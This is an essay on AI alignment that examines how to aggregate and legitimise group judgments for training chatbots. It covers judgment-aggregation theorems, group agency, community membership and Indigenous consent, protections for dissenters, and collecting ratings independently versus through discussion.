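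If every member is consistent, majority voting gives consistent results when each logical link joins only two statements. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to hold both statements, so the majorities cannot contradict each other. Three majorities need not have a member in common. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proved that majority voting always respects a rule that breaks down into requirements on at most two yes-or-no questions each, and can violate any other. "Explain a ceremony if and only if the knowledge is public" passes this test, but the council's rule fails it because it ties the answer to both conditions at once. If the council had called both conditions necessary but kept the freedom to refuse even when both were met, its rule would have passed, and the same votes would have been consistent. A community that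 writes "only if" instead of "if and only if" avoids this problem, but gives the chatbot no guidance on when to say yes.

Grandi also shows that Condorcet cycles have the same structure, since transitivity ties together three statements about which option is better.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A group might hope to escape by replacing majority voting with, say, a two-thirds rule. List and Pettit proved that no substitution of this kind works. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge two independent statements and also judge whether both are true. It places three conditions on the procedure:

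- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: if members swap their sets of judgments, the group's result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and the same pattern of support has the same effect whatever the statement is.

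"Rational" means complete (accepting each statement or its negation), consistent (never accepting both) and deductively closed (accepting whatever follows from the statements accepted). According to the theorem, no procedure that meets its three conditions on procedures always produces rational group judgments.

The council's votes can be used to show most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters. Two members accept that the knowledge is public, two that the use is respectful, and two that the conditions do not both hold, so the procedure must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires the group to accept that both conditions hold. This implies that the knowledge is public, which the group has not accepted.

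The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding members in pairs, with one member accepting both conditions and the other rejecting both, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept that both conditions hold while the other half deny it. The statement and its negation then have equal support, so the procedure must accept both or neither. No step depends on a majority threshold, so the proof covers every threshold.

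This is related to Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List later derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from a similar theorem about judgments.

Systematicity is the requirement most open to doubt, and List and Pettit call it demanding. Under it, the council can't use its votes on the two conditions to settle whether the chatbot may explain, even though its own rule says that those conditions decide the question. Most practical solutions drop systematicity.

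### Ways out, and what each needs from raters

The table compares four procedures on the council's votes.

| Procedure | How it decides | What to ask each member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Majority vote on the conditions; the rule supplies the answer | Is the knowledge public? Is the use respectful? | Explain |
| Conclusion-based | Majority vote on the answer alone | May the chatbot explain? | Refuse |
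| Sequential | Majority votes in a fixed order; earlier results override later votes | All three questions, after the group has agreed on their order | Depends on the order |
| Distance-based | The permitted set of answers closest to the members' own sets | All three questions, keeping each person's answers together | A tie, on the usual measure |

The premise-based procedure suits a body that has to give reasons and reuse them. If a historian asks about the ceremony next month, the council has already decided that the knowledge is public and only needs to judge the historian's purpose. But members may have to accept an answer that most or even all of them reject, as the employees would. They must also agree on which questions are premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. An elder might be more certain that nobody should explain the ceremony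 than of any definition of "public", and reason backwards from that conclusion.

Ordinary preference labels suit the conclusion-based procedure, which uses only verdicts. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, note that this procedure leaves the premises unspecified. The developer would know that the council refused the pupil but would not know what to tell the historian, because the label does not show whether the council objected to the play or to disclosing the words at all.

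Under a sequential procedure, the council explains the ceremony if it votes on the two conditions first. If it votes first on whether to explain, it refuses, and the order of the remaining questions determines its reason. If it next votes on whether the knowledge is public, the majority says yes, so the council must hold that the play is disrespectful. The pupil could then come back with an essay instead of a play. If it next votes on whether the use is respectful, the majority again says yes, so the council must hold that the knowledge is private, and the chatbot would turn everyone away. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, observes that this dependence on order can be a virtue when some questions, such as constitutional ones, really are more basic. It also gives power to whoever sets the agenda, which for a group polled online would usually be the person who designed the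 form.

For each set of answers that the council's rule permits, the distance-based procedure counts how many answers each member would have to change to match it. It then picks the set with the lowest total as the compromise.

| Permitted set of answers | Changes for chair, secretary, treasurer | Total | Total without double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, respectful, explain | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
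| Public, disrespectful, refuse | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Private, respectful, refuse | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Private, disrespectful, refuse | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 |

The usual count ends in a three-way tie between the members' own positions, so the council would need another rule to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Duddy and Piggins that this method counts one disagreement twice. The chair and the treasurer disagree about whether the knowledge is public, and their disagreement about explaining follows from that. Duddy and Piggins would instead count the fewest logically coherent changes needed to turn one set of answers into another. On that measure the chair's position wins outright and the chatbot explains the ceremony, so the outcome depends on a seemingly technical choice of how to measure distance.

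A developer could not run this procedure on ordinary crowd work, because it requires every member's answers to all the linked questions. For most InstructGPT comparisons, only one contractor gave a judgment.

Each procedure that draws on several questions also gives members a reason to misreport. Under the premise-based procedure, the treasurer could stop the explanation by pretending to find the play disrespectful, which would change the vote on that condition from two-to-one in favor to two-to-one against. List reports a proof that a procedure resists this kind of manipulation exactly when it judges each statement by the votes on that statement alone and extra support never counts against a statement. A group that escapes the theorem by letting votes on other statements affect a judgment therefore has to rely on its members' honesty, or on their knowing each other well enough to notice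 a lie. Endriss and colleagues proved that working out a successful lie under the premise-based procedure can be computationally hard when there are many linked questions. They warn against relying on this for protection, and the treasurer could work out the lie easily.

Other ways to avoid the contradiction keep systematicity but give up another condition. The council could leave some questions unanswered by requiring more than two-thirds support for any judgment. Any three groups of that size must have a member in common, so the contradiction cannot arise. But in a council of three this rule requires unanimity, so the votes above would settle nothing. List describes stalemate as the drawback of supermajority rules, since small minorities can veto any judgment. A group can also give up anonymity and appoint one person, perhaps the chair, whose judgments always become the group's. List and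 Pettit find it more realistic to let that person decide only when a contradiction arises, and to allow appeals, although this gives up systematicity as well.

Finally, members' views may come to align, so that the members could stand in a line with everyone who says yes on one side and everyone who says no on the other, in the same order for every question. In an odd-numbered group, the majority then gives the same answers as the person in the middle, so its answers are consistent. The council could reach this alignment if one member changed their mind. If the secretary shows the treasurer the old newspaper and the treasurer concedes that the knowledge is public, the votes become three to none on publicity and two to one on both respect and explaining. Polling members separately cannot produce that change. Discussion doesn't always produce it either, and List treats whether it does as an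 empirical question for each group.

### Whether the group itself has a view

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue more broadly that some groups are agents in their own right. As List summarizes the position in *Group agency and social ontology*, good social science often requires researchers to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups as well as to individuals, although group agency has "individualistic" foundations. On this view, the company in the electrocution example can judge the pay sacrifice worthwhile when none of its members does, without any mysterious collective force, so knowing every member's opinion on that question would not reveal the company's.

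Groups that pursue a purpose over time also face pressure to keep their judgments consistent. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If it settles each question by a fresh majority vote, it may promise a budget that does not add up. To avoid this, it must let its earlier judgments constrain new ones or revise the earlier ones. A group that reliably does this behaves much like a single reasoner, which List and Pettit consider enough to make it an agent.

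The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the book philosophically interesting mainly for the tension between its claim that group agents are real and irreducible and its commitment to explaining the social world only in terms of individuals. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronize their intentions.

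An individualist can accept all the mathematics and still deny that the group has a view. A share's closing price may match no trader's estimate of its value, but that doesn't mean the stock exchange has an opinion. Defenders of group agency can answer that an exchange never checks its prices for contradictions, whereas a council that finds a contradiction in its minutes will try to repair it. The individualist can reply that individual people, such as the chair, the secretary and the treasurer, do the checking.

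The moral side of the reply matters more for AI training. On this view, only persons have interests, and a group decision is a means of serving them. If the chatbot explains the ceremony against the council's wishes, it may hurt the families, but the council is not a further victim. List and Pettit partly agree. The philosopher Rachael Briggs describes them as concluding that group agents should have legal rights and responsibilities, but that their rights should be more limited than those of individuals.

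### Whether recording decisions requires group agency

A developer that only wants to know what the three council members think can poll them. But if the council has a right to decide the matter and the developer means to respect that right, the developer needs to record the council's decision and the rule that produced it, because the members' labels do not determine the decision. This argument does not require the council to have beliefs or interests of its own, just as courts act on a jury's verdict without first deciding whether the jury has a mind.

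Individualists also have reasons to want the decision on record. Suppose the treasurer agrees to publish the ceremony's history in return for a promise that its words stay private. If the developer then polls the three members separately and follows the majority on each point, it may publish the words as well. That would harm the treasurer, a person with interests, who gave something up and got nothing in return.

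The individualist's most serious challenge is that if only people's interests count, a developer could try to measure those interests directly and treat the meeting as a poor substitute. Sometimes measurement would do better. A survey would show that all three employees oppose the pay sacrifice, while a premise-based vote would miss this. But members usually disagree about what would serve them and how to weigh one person's loss against another's. A developer that picks a formula for this settles the disagreement for them, when the group's procedure was meant to settle it. If a procedure gives a result that nobody wants, the employees can reopen the question, and they are better placed than the developer to judge whether the conditions or the answer should change.

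The two views can still lead to different practices. Suppose everyone on the council has retired and been replaced since it ruled on the ceremony. Someone who believes in group agency would say the same council still holds the same judgment. An individualist would ask why the ruling should bind the new members. If they joined on those terms and can repeal the ruling, the chatbot should keep following it for now, but the individualist has more reason to ask for a review date.

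Even if a group counts as an agent, that would not be enough to justify following its decisions, either. A local film club could pass every test of group agency that List and Pettit propose and still have no right to decide whether a chatbot explains the families' ceremony.

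## Who belongs to the group, who speaks for it, and what protects dissenters

The film club has no particular connection with the ceremony, so it has no right to decide about it. The families do have a connection, but "the families" could mean everyone descended from the people the procession commemorates, only those who still attend, or the council of three that looks after the ceremony. These groups may give different answers, so before a developer gathers any data, somebody has to say which group decides.

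### Four things that people call a community

| Unit | Who takes part | How it decides | Whom it can speak for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | People chosen by lot to resemble a public | By rules that the organisers supply | Itself, and the public only as far as a body with authority over the matter accepts this |
| Assembly of members | Any member who turns up | By the members' own rules | All members, absentees included |
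| Representatives | People whom members elect or custom appoints | By the council's rules or by custom | The members, while they accept the arrangement |
| Demographic category | Anyone with a certain trait | It has no procedure | Nobody |

A random sample can include people who never go to meetings, but nobody outside the sample has agreed to follow its decisions. Members have agreed to follow the decisions of their assembly, although those with small children or night shifts may seldom attend. Representatives can work on a question for months, and customary representatives, such as elders, may know things that other members don't, like which words of a ceremony are private. Members can vote out an elected council, but they may have no way to remove an elder.

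A survey of a demographic category, such as the town's women over sixty, gives a developer only a statistic about individual opinions. If some of these women founded an association with its own rules, the association could make collective decisions, but only for its members.

Developers can't reliably tell from a group's name which unit they are dealing with. For example, the "Community Assembly" in Boulder, Colorado, is a sample by the table's definitions, because the city describes it as 43 randomly selected residents who met over seven Saturdays to discuss neighbourhood planning.

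### The Snohomish County civic assembly

In May and June 2026, a civic assembly organised by the nonprofit Civic Genius spent three weekends considering how the government of Snohomish County, near Seattle, should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative sample of 40 residents. To reach people without a permanent address, organisers also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers. Participants received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare.

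New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents deliberated and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. The group that voted was smaller. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with the vendor Civic Marketplace, reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped settle the final recommendations. The organisers had balanced the original 40 by age, gender, race and geography, but the final group kept that balance only if the 11 people missing at the end were similar to the 29 who remained.

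Participants voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed at least 80% support to pass. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes one that failed with 79%. It would have told the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments. If all 29 participants voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24. The final report listed it and several dozen others with between 50% and 80% support as having "broad support", so readers can also see proposals that did not pass.

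A developer could use some of the results almost unchanged. For example, more than 95% of the participants agreed that the county should immediately tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and a developer could instruct a county chatbot to do this. But the 35 recommendations are advice. The county council had passed a resolution supporting the process, and its members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but the council had not agreed to be bound by them, which Coyne's authority model would require. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognized the work in July, which is a smaller step than adopting the recommendations. The county's more than 870,000 residents also gave the 29 participants no mandate.

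People outside the sample also decided what its members could discuss and whom they could question. One participant, Jessica Rhodes, told KNKX that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The director of Civic Genius replied that the discussion had to keep to what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some negotiation the facilitators put these in an appendix. Several participants wanted to question county staff, but the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although one council member had recommended sending people from the IT department.

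### Sampling a culture and consulting a community

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* mentions that the county includes three federally recognized Native American tribes. Random selection does not guarantee any of them a seat. If a tribe's members make up 1% of a county, a simple random draw of 40 residents has a 67% chance of including none of them. Software that balances a sample by race might add a member, but that person would attend as a resident and could not commit the tribe to anything. One of the three, the Tulalip Tribes, has a constitution and an elected board of directors, and a county that wants the tribe's position has to ask the board.

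Much research on cultural alignment goes no further than choosing whom to sample. In one of the more careful examples, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build a dataset called Re³Culture. They used nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and self-described identity together to check that participants belonged to the culture they would describe. They then sampled across ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. Participants chose situations they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote a suitable reply. They did this twice, once for their own view and once for what they believed their community expects.

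Yao and colleagues call these groups "representative communities". They kept each person's answers separate instead of averaging them into one national profile, which suits research on how values vary. But the participants never had to settle their differences, and nobody could refuse a use of the data on behalf of the others. A panel of 150 South Koreans is not one of the institutions that make decisions for South Koreans.

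Consulting a community starts with its own institutions. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to seek Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent "through their own representative institutions". Consent is free if nobody has pressured the community, prior if the community gives it before the project starts, and informed if the community knows what the project involves. Timing matters in AI training because deleting a text from a dataset does not remove what a finished model has learned from it. The Declaration is addressed to states and is not a treaty, so companies follow it by choice unless national law requires them to.

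The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data experts, applied the same idea to data in its 2019 CARE Principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Many scientists already followed the FAIR principles for making data easy to find and reuse, but those don't cover whether a community wants its data shared. Under CARE, Indigenous peoples have both collective and individual rights to consent to the collection and use of their data. In the town's case, a cousin who enjoys reciting the ceremony's words would need the community's consent to license them to a developer, and the council of three would need the cousin's consent to hand over a recording of the cousin.

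Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, exercises this kind of control. It belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that it collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition. Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License is named after a Māori principle of guardianship. Under the license, Te Hiku is the data's caretaker, not its owner. Other people need permission to use the data, and benefits should go back to the people it came from.

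Te Hiku's staff contrasted this with Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, some of it in te reo Māori. In a 2023 article, they asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data and who had given it the right to build on them. Some of the speakers may have posted their recordings willingly, but that doesn't answer the second question. Te Hiku is a broadcaster owned by five iwi, and te reo Māori belongs to many more, so "caretaker" describes its role better than "representative".

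Indigenous peoples make decisions in different ways, although outsiders often assume that they decide by consensus. The Haudenosaunee Confederacy, in what is now New York State and Canada, describes a Grand Council whose chiefs, chosen by clan mothers, work towards being of one mind. The Navajo Nation elects a 24-member legislature that passes laws by vote. A developer therefore has to ask each people who can give consent and how they give it.

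### Who decides who belongs

Suppose the town plans a vote on how its chatbot should present the procession, and 30 relatives who have moved away ask to take part. The 100 residents vote on the request and reject it, 55 to 45. If the 30 relatives had also voted, all in favour, it would have passed, 75 to 55. Each group of voters would therefore approve its own membership, and a further vote on which group should have decided would again depend on who was allowed to vote.

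A group cannot vote on who its members are unless it already has members, so democratic procedure alone cannot determine who the first voters are. The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983.

One popular answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), pointed out that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. He argued that to avoid this circularity, the principle would have to cover anyone whom any possible decision might affect. That comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything, which would hardly be practical for running a town procession, let alone a chatbot.

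Most groups inherit their boundaries and revise them later. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises that these peoples may determine their own membership according to their customs. This is workable because they already have members who can decide, but it does not help a person whom the inherited rule excludes. In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member whose husband was Navajo, brought up her children on the Pueblo's land, but they could not inherit her home. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she could not challenge the rule in federal court. The judgment protected the Pueblo's power to define its own membership. Martinez could still try to persuade the Pueblo's government to change the rule, but her children could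 not vote in its elections.

A developer can't solve the boundary problem, but it usually chooses the group, so it should publish its choice and its reasons. It should also let people who think they were wrongly left out complain to someone outside the group. Limiting what the group decides helps too, because a mistake about membership does less damage if the group controls only what the chatbot says about one ceremony.

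Memberships also overlap. A Tulalip citizen who lives in Everett is both a member of the tribe and a resident of the county. The subject often determines which group decides, so the county sets rules for its own chatbot and the tribe sets rules for its own ceremonies. Dividing decisions by subject helps less for people whose interests neither group represents well, such as Native people who live in a city far from their own nation's land. In King County, the next county to the south, the new executive's transition committee recommended a "Tribal Consultation and Urban Confer". In US federal practice, officials consult tribal governments and separately "confer" with organisations that serve Native people in cities. The committee thus recommended two channels because neither reaches everyone.

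A group's decisions can affect people who don't belong to it. Snohomish County uses licence-plate cameras, which presumably also record drivers from elsewhere. County employees may have to follow the assembly's recommendations, and some may live outside the county. Giving everyone affected a vote would bring back Goodin's problem. But a group can still hear and answer outsiders' objections before it decides, much as a planning board hears the neighbours of a proposed development.

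### When the group silences its own members

The most serious objection to collective authority is that a group may use it to control its own women, young people, minorities and heretics. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that controlling women is one of the main aims of many cultures, and that much of this control happens at home, where outsiders do not see it. The people who speak for a culture are mostly its older men, so a state that grants rights to the group risks strengthening those men against the women they claim to speak for. Okin concluded that women, especially young women, need full representation in any negotiation over group rights.

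The objection is stronger for a chatbot, because a model trained on their principles can apply them whenever a girl asks a question the elders disapprove of, even when no elder is present. If the developer then advertises that "the community" approved the model, the record also omits the girl's disagreement.

Will Kymlicka, a liberal defender of minority rights, partly answers this in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from decisions made by the wider society, while internal restrictions limit its members' freedom to question its traditions and authorities. Kymlicka supports external protections where they make groups more equal, and rejects internal restrictions. The families' council creates an external protection if it keeps the ceremony's words from tourists, but it imposes an internal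 restriction if it tells the chatbot not to help a young woman from one of the families who wants to hold her own ceremony.

A chatbot usually can't make this distinction, because it doesn't know who is asking. If it withholds the words from everybody, it also withholds them from the young woman, who has a better claim to them than a tourist. The council could tell members the words in person and have the chatbot refer them to the council, but then the young woman would have to ask the people she is breaking away from.

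Kymlicka also separates judging a restriction from having the right to impose a remedy. He generally opposes a state forcing liberal rules on a self-governing national minority, and prefers that outsiders support reformers within it. A developer is in an easier position than a state because it can decline to train a model on the council's restriction without forcing the families to do anything.

The philosopher Chandran Kukathas would interfere less. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he defends a society in which groups may live by illiberal rules as long as members are free to leave. Okin had already answered this kind of argument in a 2002 article on "realistic rights of exit". She argued that girls in strict communities often get less schooling, marry earlier and learn that a good woman obeys, so those with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Ayelet Shachar adds in *Multicultural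 Jurisdictions* (2001) that if leaving is a woman's only remedy, she must choose between her rights and her culture, while the group changes nothing.

Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving a family. A developer can offer a version without the group's rules, which may be enough protection for an adult with her own phone. It does little for a pupil whose school provides only the group's version, or for someone whose relatives can see that she switched. It also does nothing for members who want to stay and change the rules. They need a voice in the group's procedure, such as guaranteed places for women and younger members, or a secret ballot like Snohomish County's. A secret ballot makes it harder to punish people for how they vote, but it doesn't address pressure to conform during the discussion.

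In the same volume, the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged other women's traditions from outside and gave little weight to how those women understood them. Many women want to reform their religion or community and don't want to be rescued from it. This is a good reason to ask the women themselves, as Okin also wanted, but a weaker reason to accept the elders' account of what the women think.

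Collecting judgments separately doesn't avoid the problem, since a majority of isolated raters can outvote a minority just as a council can, and people are less likely to notice. But unlike a council of elders, it lets a woman answer without her uncle in the room. A developer could keep the council's ruling as the decision but also survey members privately and compare their answers by age and sex. If most women under thirty reject a rule that the council calls unanimous, the developer has grounds to send the question back before training on it.

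### A moral floor, and who sets it

Better representation does not stop a group from freely adopting a rule that harms a few of its members. Kazeev and Phan (2026) therefore argue in *Position* that there should be some standards no group can override, and that developers should align AI "to our aspirations, not our flaws". They warn that a model that faithfully reproduces each population's views will also reproduce its biases. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations. In a survey they cite, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

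Their "non-negotiable floor" has four parts. Competence, meaning that the system solves the user's actual problem, is the objective. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are limits that the system may not trade away for a better result. Kazeev and Phan leave much open above this floor. They say a model should adapt its language and manners to local custom and present the range of reasonable views on questions such as growth versus conservation.

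They anticipate the complaint that the floor is a product of Western culture. They grant that their defence comes from within a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popular approval: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness against how predictably and evenly a society applies its rules. They also answer the democratic objection by distinguishing the legitimacy of a procedure from the quality of its outcomes, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination.

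This floor would stop the families' council from having the chatbot deny that a breakaway ceremony exists. It gives much less protection to the young woman who wants to hold one, because the chatbot could openly refuse to discuss the subject without lying or breaking the law. Kazeev and Phan accept that refusal satisfies all their constraints, though it reduces competence. Requiring lawfulness gives her no more protection, because a government can apply a discriminatory law predictably and evenly. Kazeev and Phan say that a model need not obey every unjust statute, but their measure of lawfulness can't identify the unjust ones. To protect her, the floor would need to include a right to information or to equal treatment. No benchmark settles whether she has such a right, so the argument that makes their floor look neutral does not cover the protection dissenters most need.

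Who sets the floor therefore matters. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish it in numbered versions, with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They also say that no new institution is necessary, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. This leaves communities able to object but not to decide. Kazeev and Phan distrust negotiation among all the affected parties because parties with bad values might write those values into the result, but the people who design benchmarks could do the same.

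Human rights agreements are a better place to start. The UN Declaration gives Indigenous peoples collective rights over their institutions and heritage, guarantees its rights equally to men and women, and asks states to give particular attention to elders, women, young people and people with disabilities. Indigenous representatives took part in more than two decades of negotiation over it, though states had the final vote and many communities had no delegate. Still, a developer that refuses a council's rule because it conflicts with the Declaration is applying a standard that Indigenous peoples helped to write, which is easier to defend than one the company wrote alone.

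### What a community's norms say about one user

A chatbot may also be wrong to assume that a user shares their community's values. In Re³Culture, Yao and colleagues used a standard questionnaire about basic values and found an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. People's own values also differed from what they believed their community expected. Yao and colleagues warn that perceived expectations may favour highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people privately think.

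Language models role-playing community members matched these perceived expectations better than people's personal values in nearly every culture tested. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults and, in Singapore, the Chinese, Malay and Indian groups better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A model that guesses a user's values from nationality is therefore likely to reproduce the culture's public image.

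Even a person's own general values poorly predict what they will prioritize in a particular case. Yao and colleagues used participants' questionnaire answers to predict which of two values each person would put first in a concrete situation, and were right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. People may also agree on an answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about social order.

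These results support using information about a community to inform a reply, but not to override the values a user expresses. Suppose a user in Seoul asks how to tell their parents that they are changing careers. The chatbot can reasonably mention that many families would expect to discuss the decision first. If the user replies that they have already decided and want help with the wording, the chatbot has no good reason to keep arguing that the family should have a say, because answers from 150 strangers don't give anyone authority over the user's career.

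A user's values don't override a group's decision about something the group has the right to control. A tourist who says that he values openness is not thereby entitled to the words of the families' ceremony. But if the young woman from the families says that she values independence, the chatbot should help her plan her own ceremony, whatever the council expects of its members.

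## Gathering judgments through discussion

Once a developer knows which group may decide a question, it can gather the group's judgments by asking members one at a time or by letting them discuss the question first. Most preference datasets come from people working alone, for good reasons.

### Keeping raters apart

In 2025 Meta collected Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons of chatbot replies. Despite the dataset's name, the raters took part as individuals, not as communities. Their instructions were to rely only on their own opinion, to ignore what the company or other people might value, and not to be influenced by news or social media. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers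 can see how opinion divides on each one. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing.

The raters worked independently, but Zhang and colleagues made the replies depend on one another. When a model writes four replies to the same prompt separately, they tend to express the same values. In tests on everyday prompts, only 15% of such sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four replies together that represented diverse values. In one training experiment, an AI judge picked the more traditional reply in each set, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on its choices. The judge found the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's 81% of the time after training on the varied sets, compared with 49%, no better than chance, after training on ordinary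 sets.

Keeping raters apart has two main advantages. If twelve people judge separately, some will err in one direction and some in the other, so their mistakes partly cancel when a developer averages the answers. Raters also can't pressure each other, so a junior councillor can contradict the mayor, or a niece her uncle, without the other person finding out. Separate work is also easier to arrange, because the raters don't all have to be free at the same time.

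### What twelve people are worth as evidence

Talking makes errors less likely to cancel, and a standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the loss. Suppose $n$ people estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of their estimates then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

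Independent estimates would give $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore worth as much as this number of independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Twelve members with $\rho = 0.5$ provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent members ($12/6.5$). Adding members barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent members cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

People's errors can be correlated even if they never meet. Twelve neighbours who have read the same inaccurate leaflet will share its mistakes, and at a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ their average is only as accurate as that of 5.7 independent people. Discussion usually raises the correlation further, since one persuasive mistake can spread to everyone, but it may also make each person's judgment more accurate. If it raises $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.5, it must cut the variance of each person's error by slightly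 more than two-thirds to keep the average as accurate as before. Splitting people into smaller groups limits this loss of accuracy. With a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between them, the average of three separate groups of four is as accurate as that of 4.8 independent people.

Members influence one another during discussion, which is a drawback when their labels serve as evidence, for instance about whether a dose is safe or how many residents find a word offensive. But when a nine-member town council decides how its chatbot should answer a visitor, it isn't estimating a quantity, so there are no errors to average out. The members are supposed to influence one another, and they produce one decision however much they do so. For training, the number of decisions matters, so a council that has settled forty questions has supplied forty examples, even if the developer stores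 nine identical labels for each.

### Labels without a settled view behind them

The case for independence assumes that people already have a judgment to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found that many labels don't reflect a settled view. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. When two prompts were paraphrases of each other, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

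Such instability doesn't necessarily average out. The less consistent raters, whose removal flipped 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts, gave lower harm scores than the more consistent ones. This result depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. They compared how much a person's scores varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across a random selection of that person's scores. A rater who separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones can look inconsistent by this measure, while someone who gives them all the maximum looks perfectly consistent. That could partly explain why the more consistent raters gave higher scores. In a simulation with panels of five, the majority label flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The labels therefore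 depend on which raters a developer keeps, but this doesn't establish that the more consistent half had better judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

Discussion can help with a question such as the drone at the memorial procession, where a councillor may not think about the families until somebody mentions them. It cannot help much with a rating of "Hello", because there is nothing to discuss.

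### When arguing helps

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements crowd workers could settle through discussion. Workers first labelled ten short texts alone. In one task they judged whether a text was sarcastic, and in the other whether it stated a particular relation, a question with a known answer. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups argued by text message in two rounds, under pseudonyms. Each worker then privately chose one of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable", before seeing the others' final choices. Workers with few disputes received extra labelling tasks, so nobody could save effort by agreeing.

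Discussion could make answers more accurate, and the back-and-forth seems to help. In *Cicero* (2019), live argument between workers raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a relation task, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems with more limited interaction. Whether a group resolved its dispute depended on how divided it was at the start and why, and on how much and how well its members argued.

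Accuracy only applies to questions with a known answer, and the council's question about drones has none. The "irresolvable" option is the more useful part of the design for a community because it lets members report that they understand each other and still disagree, which a forced choice between two labels hides.

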